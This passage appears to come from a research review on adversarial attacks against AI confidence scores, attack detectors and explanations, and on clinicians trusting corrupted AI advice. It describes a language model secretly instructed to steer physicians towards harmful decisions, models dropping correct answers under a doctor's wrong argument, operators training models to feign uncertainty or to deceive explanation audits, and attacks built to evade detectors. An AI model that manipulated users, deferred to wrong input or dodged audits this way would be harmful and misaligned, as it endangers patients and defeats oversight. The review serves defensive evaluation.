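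A model can have a low expected calibration error (ECE) even when its confidence scores do not distinguish wrong answers from right ones. For example, a model that assigns 90% confidence to every answer and is right 90% of the time has an ECE of zero, but its scores cannot be used to identify the 10% that are wrong.

The risk-coverage curve measures how well confidence ranks the cases. The evaluator sets a confidence threshold and accepts only answers above it. Coverage is the share of cases accepted, and risk is the error rate among them. In the example, accepting everything gives a risk of 20.2%, and accepting only the 600 confident answers gives 60% coverage and 7% risk. Moving the threshold traces the whole curve. Herzog, Eusebi and Cavallaro (2025) point out in *On the Reliability and Stability of Selective Methods in Malware Classification Tasks* that recalibrating a model rarely improves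 the curve, because it changes the confidence scores but usually not their order.

A model that abstains on uncertain cases can have a lower error rate on the rest and still miss disease. *Uncertainty-Aware Prediction Across Endoscopic Domains* reports that accuracy on gastrointestinal images rose from 68.3% to 85.2% when the model kept only the quarter of cases it was most confident about. Most of the gain came from normal images. The model found only 61.1% of the abnormal images in that quarter.

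Whether abstention is worthwhile also depends on what happens next. *Uncertainty-Aware Selective Prediction in Brain-Tumour MRI Classification* notes that withholding an answer adds almost no burden if a radiologist would have read the scan anyway, but a much larger one if the patient has to be scanned again.

Herzog and colleagues tested Android malware classifiers over 30 months of real changes in apps, retraining them monthly. They scored detection by F1, which combines the share of malware found with the share of alarms that were correct. The classifier with the best F1 never had the most reliable confidence ranking, and for most classifiers, abstention lowered the F1 of the answers they kept. Ordinary changes in the apps were enough to make the confidence scores unreliable, even though nobody was attacking the scores.

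### Corrupting the confidence and leaving the answer alone

Attackers can aim for confident errors, as in Biggio and colleagues' early method. The attack in *Adversarial robustness of a U-Net-based model observer for CT protocol optimization* has a setting for how strongly the model must favor the wrong answer over the right one. Raising it produces more confident errors but requires larger changes to the image. Low values made almost no difference because the errors already met the required margin.

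An attacker can also change a model's confidence scores without changing its predicted labels. *Calibration Attacks* (2024) defines a class of such attacks, which leave accuracy unaffected.

Khanmohammadi, Miahi and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-Language Model Confidence Is Not a Property of the Answer*, attacked four models that answer questions about everyday images, changing each pixel by up to 8/255. The attack lowered confidence in right answers and raised it in wrong ones without changing a word of the answers. They measured the chance that a right answer gets more confidence than a wrong one, where 0.5 is guessing. Across seven ways of reading confidence, the median was between 0.72 and 0.83 on clean images and 0.09 or lower under attack, which means wrong answers usually got more confidence than right ones.

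That attacker knew which answers were right. A more realistic attacker assumed that confident answers were right and lowered their confidence. For the two measures tested this way, the ranking score fell to between 0.26 and 0.46, which is still worse than guessing.

When an attack distorts confidence scores, a system that abstains on low confidence can do harm. In an invented example, a model gets 80 of 100 answers right. Normally the system accepts 70 of the right answers and 2 of the wrong ones, so 97% of accepted answers are right. Under attack it accepts 15 right and 17 wrong, so only 47% are right, compared with 80% if the hospital had accepted every answer. Khanmohammadi and colleagues found this pattern in all 12 combinations of model and question set when they aimed the attack at the system's own confidence measure. A milder version, designed against a different measure, made the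 system accept up to 84.8% of the wrong answers it had previously rejected.

A second, separately trained model can check the first, but the protection depends on limiting the attacker's access to it. The checking model's ranking averaged 0.66 on clean images and 0.57 under attack when the attacker had no access to that model. The average fell to 0.48 when the attacker could query its scores and to 0.29 with full access.

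These results suggest a possible risk in medicine but do not measure it. The images were not medical, the attacker had full access to the answering model, and the attack had to be calculated separately for each image. Resaving the image as a compressed JPEG reduced the range over which the attacker could move the confidence by between a quarter and two thirds. On long answers, some confidence measures stayed above chance for two of the four models.

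### Robust training can worsen the ranking

*Robustness Meets Uncertainty*, a July 2026 benchmark by Sournac, Ben Jmaa and Braeckeveldt, found that adversarial training often does not protect a network's confidence scores, even though it makes the network's answers harder to change. The benchmark used networks trained on CIFAR, the small everyday photographs described earlier, so the results may not carry over to scans or malware.

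Their main measure, AUGRC, is the share of all cases that a model both accepts and gets wrong, averaged over every level of coverage. Lower scores are better. The table gives results on CIFAR-10, averaged over clean images and images altered by AutoAttack.

| Training method | Accuracy | AUGRC |
|---|---|---|
| Standard adversarial training | 68.05% | 7.85% |
| AT-AWP | 68.07% | 8.02% |
| IKL-AT | 69.90% | 8.00% |
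| TRADES-AWP | 70.29% | 7.68% |
| EV-AT | 71.84% | 6.52% |

IKL-AT makes fewer errors than standard adversarial training, and yet its AUGRC is slightly higher. The gap of 0.15 points looks too small to matter, and its direction varied with how the researchers modified the training images. But AUGRC mixes two things, the number of errors and their ranking:

AUGRC = e²/2 + e(1 − e)q

Here e is the error rate and q is the chance that a wrong answer gets more confidence than a right one. Calculated from the benchmark's separate figures, q rises from about 15% under standard adversarial training to 21% under IKL-AT on clean images, and from about 3% to 8% on attacked images. The confidence ranking was worse in all four versions of the experiment, though the fall in errors partly hid this.

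The low values under attack are less reassuring than they look, because AutoAttack is designed to make answers wrong, not specifically to make them confident. Even against this attack, in one version of the experiment, three of the leading methods could accept only 18% to 26% of attacked images while keeping the error rate among accepted images to 5%.

Sournac and colleagues' method, EV-AT, trains a network to output an amount of evidence for each class. Adding 1 to each amount and dividing by the new total gives the probabilities. With two classes, evidence of 9 and 0 gives 91% and 9%, while evidence of 1 and 0 gives 67% and 33%. Training penalises any difference between the evidence for a clean image and for its altered version. By the same calculation as before, EV-AT ranks cases about as well as standard adversarial training, so most of its advantage comes from making fewer errors.

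### A proposed bound for medical images

Fillioux, Christodoulidis and colleagues (2026), in *CalCErt*, proposed in October 2026 to bound how badly calibrated a medical model could become under attack. For each confidence bin, the gap between accuracy and average confidence should be at most:

clean gap + √(ln(2/α) / 2m) + L × R

The first term is the gap measured on clean images. The second accounts for the bin holding only m images, where α is the accepted chance of error. In the third, R is the size of the attack and L is the model's sensitivity, or how fast its confidence changes as the image changes. The researchers estimate L from the gradient at each image and take the largest value in the bin.

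With a clean gap of 0.05, 200 images, α = 0.05 and a sensitivity term of 0.1, the bound is 0.05 + 0.096 + 0.1, or about 0.25. Answers given with 90% confidence might then be right only 65% of the time.

Fillioux and colleagues tested the bound on 11 sets of medical images with R = 0.1. For their main networks, the measured gap stayed within the bound in 90% to 99% of bins on data similar to that used to set the bound. The bound did much worse on shifted data, where it held in only 23% to 57% of bins with a ResNet-18, an older type of network. It was also loose, with an average distance of 0.32 to 0.50 from the measured gap for the two smaller main networks on familiar data.

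The bound does not guarantee safety in the worst case, because the gradient describes how confidence changes right next to the image, and that rate may be quite different a short distance away. Suppose that moving an image a distance t in some direction gives a score of 5 − 100t, and that the probability of disease is 1 / (1 + e^(−score)). At t = 0 the probability is 99.3%, and the slope there suggests that an attack of size 0.1 could change it by at most 6.6 points. But the probability falls to 50% at t = 0.05, and at t = 0.1 the model gives "healthy" a probability of 99.3%. Using the steepest slope anywhere on the path would give a valid bound, but L × R would then be 2.5, which is uninformative because a probability can never change by more than 1.

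A different problem with the sampling term is that it treats an attack as random sampling. The term comes from Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far a random sample's accuracy is likely to be from that of the population, but CalCErt uses it to limit the difference between clean accuracy and accuracy under attack. If the model reads all 200 images correctly and an attacker reverses every answer, accuracy falls by 1, well beyond the term's limit of 0.096. Joel and colleagues' attacks came close to reversing every answer.

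Fillioux and colleagues call their gradient estimate a first-order approximation and their work an exploratory first step. The formula is better understood as an estimate that held up against the standard attacks they tried, none of which aimed to break the bound itself. In the earlier paper *Towards Certification of Uncertainty Calibration under Adversarial Attacks* (2024), Emde, Pinto and colleagues derived exact formulas only for bounds on the Brier score, the average squared difference between stated probabilities and outcomes. Their bounds on the expected calibration error (ECE) were also approximate.

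### Uncertainty that the operator creates

The attacker can also be the system's own operator. *Confidential Guardian* (Rabanser, Shamsabadi and colleagues, 2025) describes how a dishonest operator could deny a service to certain people without openly refusing them. The operator trains the model to report low confidence for those people, so the system sends them to a slow manual review.

Their method, Mirage, trains normally on everyone else. For the chosen group it pushes the model towards nearly equal probabilities for all C classes, with a small extra amount ε for the correct one:

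correct class: ε + (1 − ε)/C

every other class: (1 − ε)/C

With two classes and ε = 0.2, the model assigns 60% confidence to the correct answer and 40% to the other. The answer is still right, but a system that requires 80% confidence will abstain on almost everyone in the group.

In a test on loan data, the researchers targeted applicants under 35 with low credit scores who wanted a home improvement loan, about 2% of the data. Overall accuracy was 91.7% before the attack and 91.8% after, so an audit of accuracy would not have detected it. The expected calibration error (ECE), which measures the gap between a model's confidence and its accuracy, rose from 0.009 to 0.029. In a test on photographs of faces that targeted white men, the ECE rose from 0.067 to 0.173, again with no loss of accuracy. An insurer could use the same method to delay claims from patients with an expensive disease.

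The proposed audit checks for an unexplained gap between low confidence and high accuracy. The operator runs the model on reference cases supplied by an auditor, then produces a zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic way to show that a calculation is correct without revealing its inputs. The proof shows that the calibration gap in every bin is below a set limit, and the auditor learns nothing else about the model. This took 0.42 seconds per case for the loan model and 333 seconds for the face model, so 1,000 reference photographs would take almost four days.

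The audit can work only if the reference cases include the people the operator targeted, and including a few may not be enough. Suppose the 60% bin holds 20 targeted people, for whom the model is right 94% of the time, and 180 others, for whom it is right 60% of the time. The bin's accuracy is 63.4%, a gap of 3.4 points that could easily pass. For the 20 alone, the gap is 34 points. An auditor therefore has to guess which groups to check. A large gap also doesn't prove dishonesty, as Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge, because models can become badly calibrated by accident.

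### Detectors built to catch attacks

Malatyński and Jaworek-Korjakowska (2026), in *Robust Detection of Directional Adversarial Attacks in Deep Neural Networks*, propose a simple attack detector for radiology that adds faint random noise to an image and checks whether the model's prediction changes. The noise barely affects the prediction for a clean image, but it often disrupts an attacker's carefully chosen alterations and pushes the prediction back towards the right answer. On chest X-rays, brain MRI and retinal photographs, the detector caught 94.8% of successful attacks and wrongly flagged 3.0% of clean images.

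Even with those figures, false alarms could outnumber real ones. If attackers alter one scan in 1,000, the hospital would investigate about 30 clean scans for each altered one.

The larger problem is that the attackers in the test did not try to avoid the detector. Each attack stopped as soon as the answer changed, leaving the image just past the model's decision boundary, where a little noise can push it back. An attacker could go further past the boundary, or search for changes that still work after noise. Malatyński and Jaworek-Korjakowska write that nobody could craft such an attack, but they did not try to make one. Khanmohammadi and colleagues tried something similar against a noise-based defence of confidence scores. In the few cases they ran, the defence seemed to hold against an attack designed without it in mind but failed against one designed to beat it.

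Vashagh and Razavi-Far (2026), in *Learning to Verify*, directly attacked several detectors on general images. Some of these detectors flag low confidence, and others flag unusual activity inside the network. Vashagh and Razavi-Far also trained a verifier, a second model that learns from images altered to fool both models. The verifier rejects the first model's answer if its own probability for that answer is too low.

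| Detector | Attack aimed at the detector? | Successful attacks missed |
|---|---|---|
| Noise check, medical images | No | 5% |
| Confidence and network activity | Yes | 97% to 100% |
| Trained verifier, type of change used in training | Yes | 51% to 57% |
| Trained verifier, another type of change | Yes | 38% to 96% |

The verifier is an improvement, but it still missed more than half of the attacks of the type it was trained to detect. When the attacker spread the change over the image in a different way, the verifier missed 96% of attacks on one dataset. Without training against attacks aimed at the verifier itself, it missed almost all attacks, even those of the familiar type.

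Most published results for security tools do not include this test. *Enhancing Decision-Making in Windows PE Malware Classification During Dataset Shifts* (2025) proposes sending uncertain files to an analyst. This is sensible for unfamiliar software, but the paper includes no defence against attackers. *A Review of Adversarial Example Detection in IoT Sensor Networks* warns that an attacker can also optimise the attack to lower the uncertainty score, so that the resulting error does not look suspicious.

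A detector that attackers can evade can still be useful if evading it weakens the attack. *SpaNN* (2025) describes a detector for visible patches that fool object-recognition systems. When the researchers redesigned the patches to avoid detection, they also became less effective at fooling the system.

### Explanations that can be changed

Explanations can disagree even when nobody has tampered with the data. *Signal or noise?* applied 12 common methods to 90 networks that read electrocardiograms and concluded that the methods are not interchangeable. The researchers also disturbed the 30% of each recording that a method marked as most important. With one method, the networks' performance fell to the level of guessing. With GradCAM, it stayed at 0.92 on a scale where 1 is perfect, so the parts GradCAM marked were evidently not the ones the networks needed most.

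Many explanation methods use the gradient, which can change abruptly where the model's answer barely changes. Suppose a risk score is twice the larger of two measurements, a and b. With a = 1.00 and b = 0.99, the score is 2.00, and a gradient explanation attributes all of it to a. If an attacker raises b to 1.01, the score becomes 2.02, and the explanation attributes all of it to b. Commonly used networks contain many such switching points. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) summarises research in which small changes to an image made its explanation almost arbitrary while barely changing the prediction.

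Attackers can sometimes disrupt a model's explanations without access to its internals. *eXIAA* (2025) did this in a single step by blending features from a second image into the original. *Artificial Intelligence-Driven Clinical Decision Support Systems* (2025) describes a different attack, which changes how the model is trained so that it performs as well as before but produces misleading explanations.

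LIME and SHAP, two popular methods for explaining predictions, change a model's inputs and observe how its output changes. Many of the altered inputs could never occur, such as a pregnant patient recorded as male. Slack and colleagues showed that a model can learn to recognise such inputs and give harmless answers to them, while discriminating against real people. An operator could use such a model to pass an inspection that relies on these explanations.

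One response is to base explanations only on inputs that could occur. El-Mahmoud, Rivas and colleagues (2026) did this for network traffic in *Protocol-Aware Auditing of Domain-Blind Feature Attribution in Network Intrusion Detection*, for example by never giving a record flags that its protocol does not use. In six settings where ordinary LIME had named the same top features every time, repeated runs of the restricted version overlapped by only 0.575 on average, where 1 means identical. The consistency of the ordinary explanations had therefore given a false impression of reliability, although the researchers also changed the sampling method at the same time.

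They also tested whether explanations reveal tampering. After an attack on the classifier, ordinary LIME ranked an altered feature first in 6.4% of cases, and the restricted version did so in 15.2%. An analyst who relied on the top feature would therefore usually examine one that the attack had not altered. The attacks targeted only the classifier, and the researchers left attacks on the explanations for later work.

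Explanations can also help attackers. *Explainable AI-based Intrusion Detection System for Industry 5.0* (2024) describes attackers using SHAP to choose the features for a malware backdoor and to evade a detector for botnets (networks of hijacked computers). If a security vendor gives customers detailed reasons for each alert, intruders may be able to use those reasons to work out what to change to avoid detection.

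### Testing a signal against an attacker who targets it

A convincing test starts with an attacker who knows how the warning signal works and tries to fool the model and defeat the signal at once. *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?* (2026) recommends testing with such an attack as well as a standard one. Against the radiology detector, the attack would search for a change that turns "pneumonia" into "normal" and keeps that answer stable under noise. Testers should set the alarm threshold on clean images beforehand, then try several types of change, including some the designers did not train for. They should also report how much access the attacker had, because a verifier that works while secret may fail once someone can query it.

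The most useful measure is the share of all attempts that cause a harmful error without a warning. Suppose an attack succeeds in 95% of attempts on an unprotected model. On the protected model, it succeeds in 60% of attempts, and half of those raise no alarm, so 30% of all attempts cause an undetected error. That is about two thirds fewer than on the unprotected model, even though the alarm detects only half of the successful attacks. The same measure works for abstention if testers count the harmful errors on which the system doesn't abstain. For explanations, they could count the harmful errors where the explanation gives a reviewer no reason to doubt the answer, although that requires testing reviewers as well.

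Testers also need to try the reverse attack, which makes correct answers look doubtful, because needless warnings could overload radiologists or force the hospital to switch to its fallback. Malatyński and Jaworek-Korjakowska's detector and El-Mahmoud and colleagues' explanations have not yet been tested against either kind of targeted attack.

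## Whether clinicians and analysts catch corrupted advice

If a model's own signals don't show that its advice is wrong, the clinician or analyst reading the advice has to notice. Two experiments from October 2026 tested whether physicians do, and their results seem to conflict. Physicians in one experiment followed a hostile model's advice into harmful decisions about half the time, while those in the other improved on a model's bad advice.

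### Hostile advice and imperfect advice

Barrit, Salvagno and colleagues (2026), in *Subversion of clinical judgment by conversational artificial intelligence*, recruited 225 physicians with expertise in neurocritical care (the intensive care of patients with severe brain injuries and illnesses) from 42 countries. Each physician discussed anonymised cases with a conversational model and made a series of decisions about diagnosis and treatment. Without telling the physicians, the researchers instructed the same model to steer them towards correct options in the aligned condition and harmful options in the adversarial condition. Experts had agreed beforehand which options were correct and which were harmful.

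| | Aligned model | Adversarial model |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful decisions | 2% | 49% |
| Correct decisions | 83% | 25% |
| Physicians with at least one harmful decision | 21 of 225 | 190 of 225 |

Of the 190 physicians who made a harmful decision with the adversarial model, 141 reported nothing unusual about it. Only two physicians said they suspected systematic steering. When physicians using the adversarial model avoided the harmful option, they made the correct decision only about half the time, compared with 85% for the aligned model.

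Each physician faced an average of five or six of these decisions per condition. If all 225 physicians had been equally easy to mislead and their decisions had been independent, about six would have avoided every harmful option. In fact, 35 did, so some physicians were probably harder to mislead than others. Clinical experience did not clearly predict which physicians these were.

Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026), in *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*, studied a model designed to recommend sepsis treatments, not to cause harm. For each patient, it finds 100 similar moments in past patients' care and recommends the combination of fluids and blood-pressure drugs that preceded the fewest deaths. On the records of 6,928 patients, its recommendations scored better overall than the treatments doctors had given, but this advantage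 disappeared in several kinds of complex case.

The researchers then gave complex cases to 228 American critical care physicians. Each physician decided one case without advice and saw one of three kinds of advice on the rest. Five sepsis experts had already rated every possible treatment.

| Advice shown | Optimal choices | Optimal choices if physicians had always followed the advice |
|---|---|---|
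| None | 47.1% | – |
| One recommended treatment | 56.3% | 31.8% |
| Two or three options to consider | 47.9% | 31.2% |
| One to three options to avoid | 42.9% | 43.2% |

Physicians shown a single recommendation did far better than they would have by following it. They also did 9 points better than unaided physicians, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.077), so the experiment does not establish that the advice helped.

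The two experiments conflict less than these figures suggest, because they use different baselines. Barrit and colleagues compared bad advice with good advice, whereas Sivaraman and colleagues compared imperfect advice with no advice and with following the advice blindly. The experiments are more comparable on how often physicians chose the exact option the model favoured. The adversarial model raised the share of harmful choices by 47 percentage points. The single sepsis recommendation raised the share of physicians choosing the recommended treatment by about 19 points, from 8.0% to 26.8%. The sepsis physicians were swayed less, but they did not clearly favour good recommendations over poor ones, since the increase did not differ significantly between the two.

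### What might explain the difference

Barrit and colleagues changed only the model's instructions, so the harmful instructions are the best explanation for the harm in their experiment. A model instructed to cause harm can favour errors that a physician is likely to accept, whereas ordinary errors occur wherever the data are misleading, whether or not the result would convince a physician.

Conversation may have made the hostile model more persuasive, but both conditions included it, so the experiment cannot isolate its effect. Wrong advice can sharply reduce accuracy even without conversation. *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026), a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms, each with a suggested rating they believed came from an AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and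 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones.

The format of the advice also matters. In the sepsis experiment, lists of options did no better than a single recommendation, and the list of options to avoid did significantly worse. Earlier research had suggested that lists might reduce over-reliance because they leave more of the reasoning to the physician. When the list of options to avoid wrongly warned against good treatments, the share of physicians choosing one of those treatments fell from 15.5% to 4.1%. Some physicians found it frustrating to receive several conflicting options. Seven wrote that the advice had made them think harder about the case or reassess it, and five of those had seen a single recommendation. One of the seven reported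 spending more time on the patient because it felt as if "someone else was watching over me judging my decision".

The sepsis task also let physicians partly correct an error. They chose from a grid of treatments, with the amount of fluid on one axis and the use of blood-pressure drugs on the other. When the recommendation was poor, many physicians picked a neighbouring square, for example by accepting the fluids but changing the drugs. These adjusted plans were optimal much more often than plans further from the recommendation. Sivaraman and colleagues call this kind of adjustment "advice adaptation". It offers less protection when only one answer is right, as when a radiologist must decide whether a scan shows a tumour. It could also do harm if the advice is extreme. A doctor who would have given 4 units of insulin might compromise with a recommendation of 10 and give 7.

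Physicians may also notice some errors more easily than others. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a 2026 review of medical education, reports that users defer more when advice is harder to check independently. A physician can compare a recommendation for more fluid with a patient's history of heart failure, but may have no quick way to check a claim about a rare drug reaction. Neither October experiment separately varied how hard the advice was to check. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* concludes that the size and persistence of automation bias vary with the task, the interface and who is accountable.

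The most likely explanation is therefore both hostile intent and a task that left less room for partial correction. Researchers could test this by giving some physicians harmful options in a conversation and others the same options as one-line recommendations. Half of each group could also receive a test result that contradicts the advice. If the one-line recommendations did as much harm, conversation would matter less than the choice of error.

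### Training and warnings

Hospitals often respond to over-reliance with training. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues tested 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour course that covered how to evaluate a model's output critically. Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six fictitious patients and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half of the physicians, three of the six recommendations contained deliberate errors. About 70% of the physicians in each group consulted the model, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

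Physicians who received only sound advice scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and those who received some flawed advice scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14.0 points for diagnostic reasoning and 18.3 points for how often physicians put the right diagnosis first. These gaps are averages over six cases, and the second group received flawed advice on only three of them. If the errors affected only those three cases, the gaps there were twice as large, at about 28 and 37 points.

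The course therefore did not prevent over-reliance, even though physicians had more than 12 minutes per patient and could ignore the model. But the trial had no untrained group, so it cannot show whether the course reduced over-reliance. It also had no group without advice, so part of the gap may reflect the benefit of good advice, as in Barrit and colleagues' experiment.

A warning about a specific case may work better than general training. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (2026), the same team gave 72 trained physicians advice from ChatGPT-5.1, again with errors in three of six cases. Half of them also saw the model's accuracy on a standard test, and an accuracy rating and coloured traffic light for each recommendation. Each rating was the average of assessments from three other models. Physicians who saw the warnings scored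 7.6 points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

The trial tested both kinds of warning together, so it does not show which one helped. The traffic light also depends on the other models detecting the error. If an attacker plants a false laboratory result in the patient's file, all three may read it and show green.

Experience seems to help against some errors. Very experienced mammogram readers resisted wrong ratings better than beginners, although wrong ratings still often misled them. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a 2026 simulation in breast imaging, also found much lower odds of automation bias among radiologists with more training, but it involved only about 20 residents. Barrit and colleagues found no clear benefit from experience. Their participants all knew the field already, which may have left less variation in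 experience to measure, or experience may help less when a model's errors come with supporting arguments.

### Seeing the advice first

Reading a model's answer before examining a patient may shape what a physician looks for. Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, tested this with 153 primary care physicians, who each diagnosed 12 images of skin conditions. In half of the study arms, physicians saw the model's suggestion from the start, and in the other half they gave their own diagnosis first. The model was right in about 79% of cases.

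The researchers called physicians deferential if they were right only on cases that the model also got right. Showing the advice first increased the share of deferential physicians most, by 19.0 points, when a language model explained the suggestion. Final overall accuracy was about the same whether or not the advice came first. This could happen if deference helped on the many cases where the model was right and hurt on the few where it was wrong. Xu and colleagues do report worse outcomes after wrong suggestions when the advice came first.

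They also concluded that physicians generally resisted wrong advice, because it hardly changed their accuracy. But the cases were so hard that physicians without help put the right diagnosis first only 11.5% of the time, so wrong advice could not lower their accuracy much further. The measure of deference has a similar problem. Each physician saw only two or three wrong suggestions, so one who ignored the model and was right 11.5% of the time would have about a 74% chance of getting all of those cases wrong, and could then count as deferential. This problem affects both orders, so the increase may still be real, but the experiment is weak evidence that physicians can withstand corrupted advice.

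Medical students deferred more than physicians did on the same task. In Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, Xu suggests that experts check an explanation against what they already know, while less experienced users may treat the explanation as evidence.

Explanations can increase deference, possibly because they draw attention away from what users are supposed to check. *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (2026) reports an eye-tracking experiment in which users spent more time looking at the explanation and less at the shift plan they were supposed to check, but the explanations did not significantly change how often users accepted the advice. If radiologists behave similarly, an attacker who corrupts both an answer and its explanation might also draw attention away from the scan.

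Asking for the clinician's opinion first is easy when the task is reading scans, but harder during a live consultation. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, a 2026 experiment, tested a voice-based system that made suggestions while physicians were still questioning the patient, and reported a sign of over-reliance. A clinic could delay the suggestions until the physician had recorded a first diagnosis, but the physician would then lose any prompt to ask a forgotten question.

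### Whether outcomes correct misplaced trust

Clinicians might learn to distrust a bad model by seeing what happens to their patients. The reliance simulation described earlier assumed something similar, with trust falling after each visible error. Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026), in *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, tested whether real physicians learn this way. They showed 105 physicians a series of 60 fictitious patients with an invented disease. An AI system had supposedly classified half of the patients as highly sensitive to a drug and half as less sensitive. The drug actually worked equally well in both groups, with 70% of treated patients recovering, compared with 20% of untreated ones.

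Although the physicians saw each result immediately, they kept favouring the patients labelled sensitive, treating 89% of them and 56% of the others. Afterwards they rated the drug's effectiveness at 69.5 out of 100 for the patients labelled sensitive and 51 for the others. The correct rating for both groups was 50.

Physicians treated more of the 30 patients falsely labelled "highly sensitive" than of the other 30, so more of them recovered (about 19, compared with about 14). A physician who noticed only the recoveries would think the classification was working. Comparing treated with untreated patients would have exposed the error, but the physicians left only about three of the "highly sensitive" patients untreated. In a second experiment, physicians failed to realise that the drug had no effect.

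The task was artificial and gave physicians no symptoms or medical history, so they could challenge the label only with outcomes. But it gave them much faster feedback than most hospitals could. Security analysts have a similar difficulty if they never investigate alerts that a model labels harmless, because they then have no outcomes that could prove the label wrong.

### Studies of security analysts

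There are few comparable studies of security analysts. According to *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage*, there is little evidence on how different trust signals affect analysts' decisions to escalate alerts. One controlled experiment, *Human-Centered Explainability in AI-Enhanced UI Security Interfaces* (2026), compared four styles of explanation and recorded when participants changed their judgment after reading one. It did not compare sound advice with advice corrupted by an attacker.

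*It is Not Yet Another Tool* (Banstola, Irving and colleagues, 2026) provides the most detailed evidence from a working security operations centre. Two researchers worked as analysts at a large university for about 14 months and built an assistant that gathers evidence and drafts reports. For the last four months, other experienced analysts could use it on real alerts. When they consulted it on a case, they reused its output in the closing report more than 90% of the time. It saved the heaviest users an estimated 30% to 50% of the time they said a manual investigation took.

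Analysts used the assistant more once it presented evidence they could easily check, including screenshots of the pages it had consulted. Such evidence could help them catch a false summary, but the reuse rate is almost no evidence of whether they did. Suppose a team handles 1,000 alerts, of which two are real attacks that the assistant wrongly calls harmless. The team would reuse 998 reports if it caught both errors and all 1,000 if it caught neither.

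Visible evidence can also increase trust without ensuring that anyone checks it. Yan, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic AI Enhances Physician Trust in Clinical Decision Making*, asked three physicians to compare models' reasoning on 315 cases. In 84% of the cases, the physicians preferred the reasoning of a model that showed its searches and calculations. But they also ranked some of its wrong answers as the ones they would most readily adopt. Nobody has measured how often analysts make the same mistake with a corrupted alert summary.

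Banstola and colleagues cite two related studies. Singh and colleagues examined 3,090 questions that 45 analysts asked language models over ten months, and found that analysts mostly wanted help interpreting technical data and made the final decisions themselves. Kramer and colleagues had 18 analysts work with summaries of 50 real incidents, and found that summaries written entirely by a model often omitted critical details or contained errors. Pandey and Bhujang's planted log entries, described earlier, caused this kind of omission. An analyst could catch it only by reading the original log, which the summary is meant to make unnecessary.

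### When the clinician misleads the model

Errors can also pass from the person to the model. A doctor may give a model a suspected diagnosis and then treat its agreement as a second opinion. Lopez, Everett and colleagues (2026), in *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations*, tested how a doctor's reasoning affects a model's answers, using 61 published hospital cases and 21 versions of eight language models. They first asked each model for a list of possible diagnoses without giving it a doctor's opinion. They then added the reasoning of either an expert or a doctor who had missed the right diagnosis, and told the model to do its own analysis.

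The expert's reasoning increased the share of lists containing the right diagnosis for every model, by an average of 20.4 percentage points. Part of that gain may be copying, because the expert had already named the diagnosis. The mistaken doctor's reasoning reduced the share by an average of 5.4 points, and 14 of the 21 versions fell significantly. GPT-4o, an older model, lost 29.8 points, while two versions of Gemini 3 Pro lost almost nothing.

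On average, models also repeated 32.1% of the mistaken doctor's recommendations that clinical reviewers had rated potentially fatal, the most severe category. When Lopez and colleagues ran each model 20 times and kept only the recommendations that appeared in more than half of the runs, the figure fell to 5.3%. Telling the model that the doctor was uncertain also restored accuracy in the three models they tried, and those models still benefited from expert input.

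Zhu, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Can Be Easily Persuaded in Clinical Decision Making*, tested what makes a doctor persuasive to a model, using three models and 308 exam-style questions. An invented but plausible argument for a wrong answer made the models abandon about 30% of the answers they had originally got right. The doctor's claimed status mattered even without an argument. Claude Sonnet 5 switched to a different answer 3.5% of the time when it was attributed to a medical student and 14.4% of the time when it was attributed to a specialist. The models were also more willing to follow a doctor who was said to have got nine previous cases right, although they never saw those cases.

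A model that changes its answer in response to a doctor's argument is less useful as an independent check. Suppose that, without hearing the argument, the model would be right in 80% of the cases the doctor gets wrong. If the argument changes 30% of those correct answers, the model is right in only 56% of the cases the doctor gets wrong. When the model agrees with the doctor's wrong answer, the doctor may become more confident in it. Two sensors can agree for a similar reason when their readings pass through the same faulty gateway.

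Corrupted advice could also spread through patient records. If a physician accepts a false diagnosis and enters it in the record, another model may later treat it as the physician's own opinion. To keep the two judgments separate, the physician could record a diagnosis before seeing the model's answer, and the model could answer without access to that diagnosis. Any false data in the file could still mislead both, and the model's first answer would not benefit from the physician's reasoning.

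### A trial in daily practice

The existing experiments contain far more errors than clinicians would expect from a working product. Half of the recommendations in Qazi and colleagues' flawed-advice group were wrong, as were 12 of the last 40 suggestions in the mammogram experiment. In daily practice, a radiologist might read hundreds of sound recommendations before seeing a corrupted one, and may have stopped checking carefully by then. Physicians in the sepsis experiment took a median of 106 seconds per case, but a short session cannot show how they would behave after six months.

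Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, propose a trial design that could measure changes in users' behaviour. They found that only 51 of 274 randomised trials of algorithmic assistance had dealt with such changes. Their design randomly assigns people to use the software throughout, to never use it, or to start or stop at different times. Researchers can then estimate how the software affects first-time users, how that effect changes with repeated use, and how well people perform after losing access.

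Suppose radiologists without software miss 10% of urgent findings. They miss 6% when they first use a model and 9% after six months. If the model then becomes unavailable, they miss 13%. A one-day trial would show a benefit of 4 points, but the lasting benefit is 1 point, and the radiologists have become worse at working alone. Wang and Baiocchi also show that randomly switching advice on and off between one person's cases can bias results, because earlier advice may affect later unaided decisions. This bias could affect the 47.1% figure for unaided physicians in the sepsis experiment.

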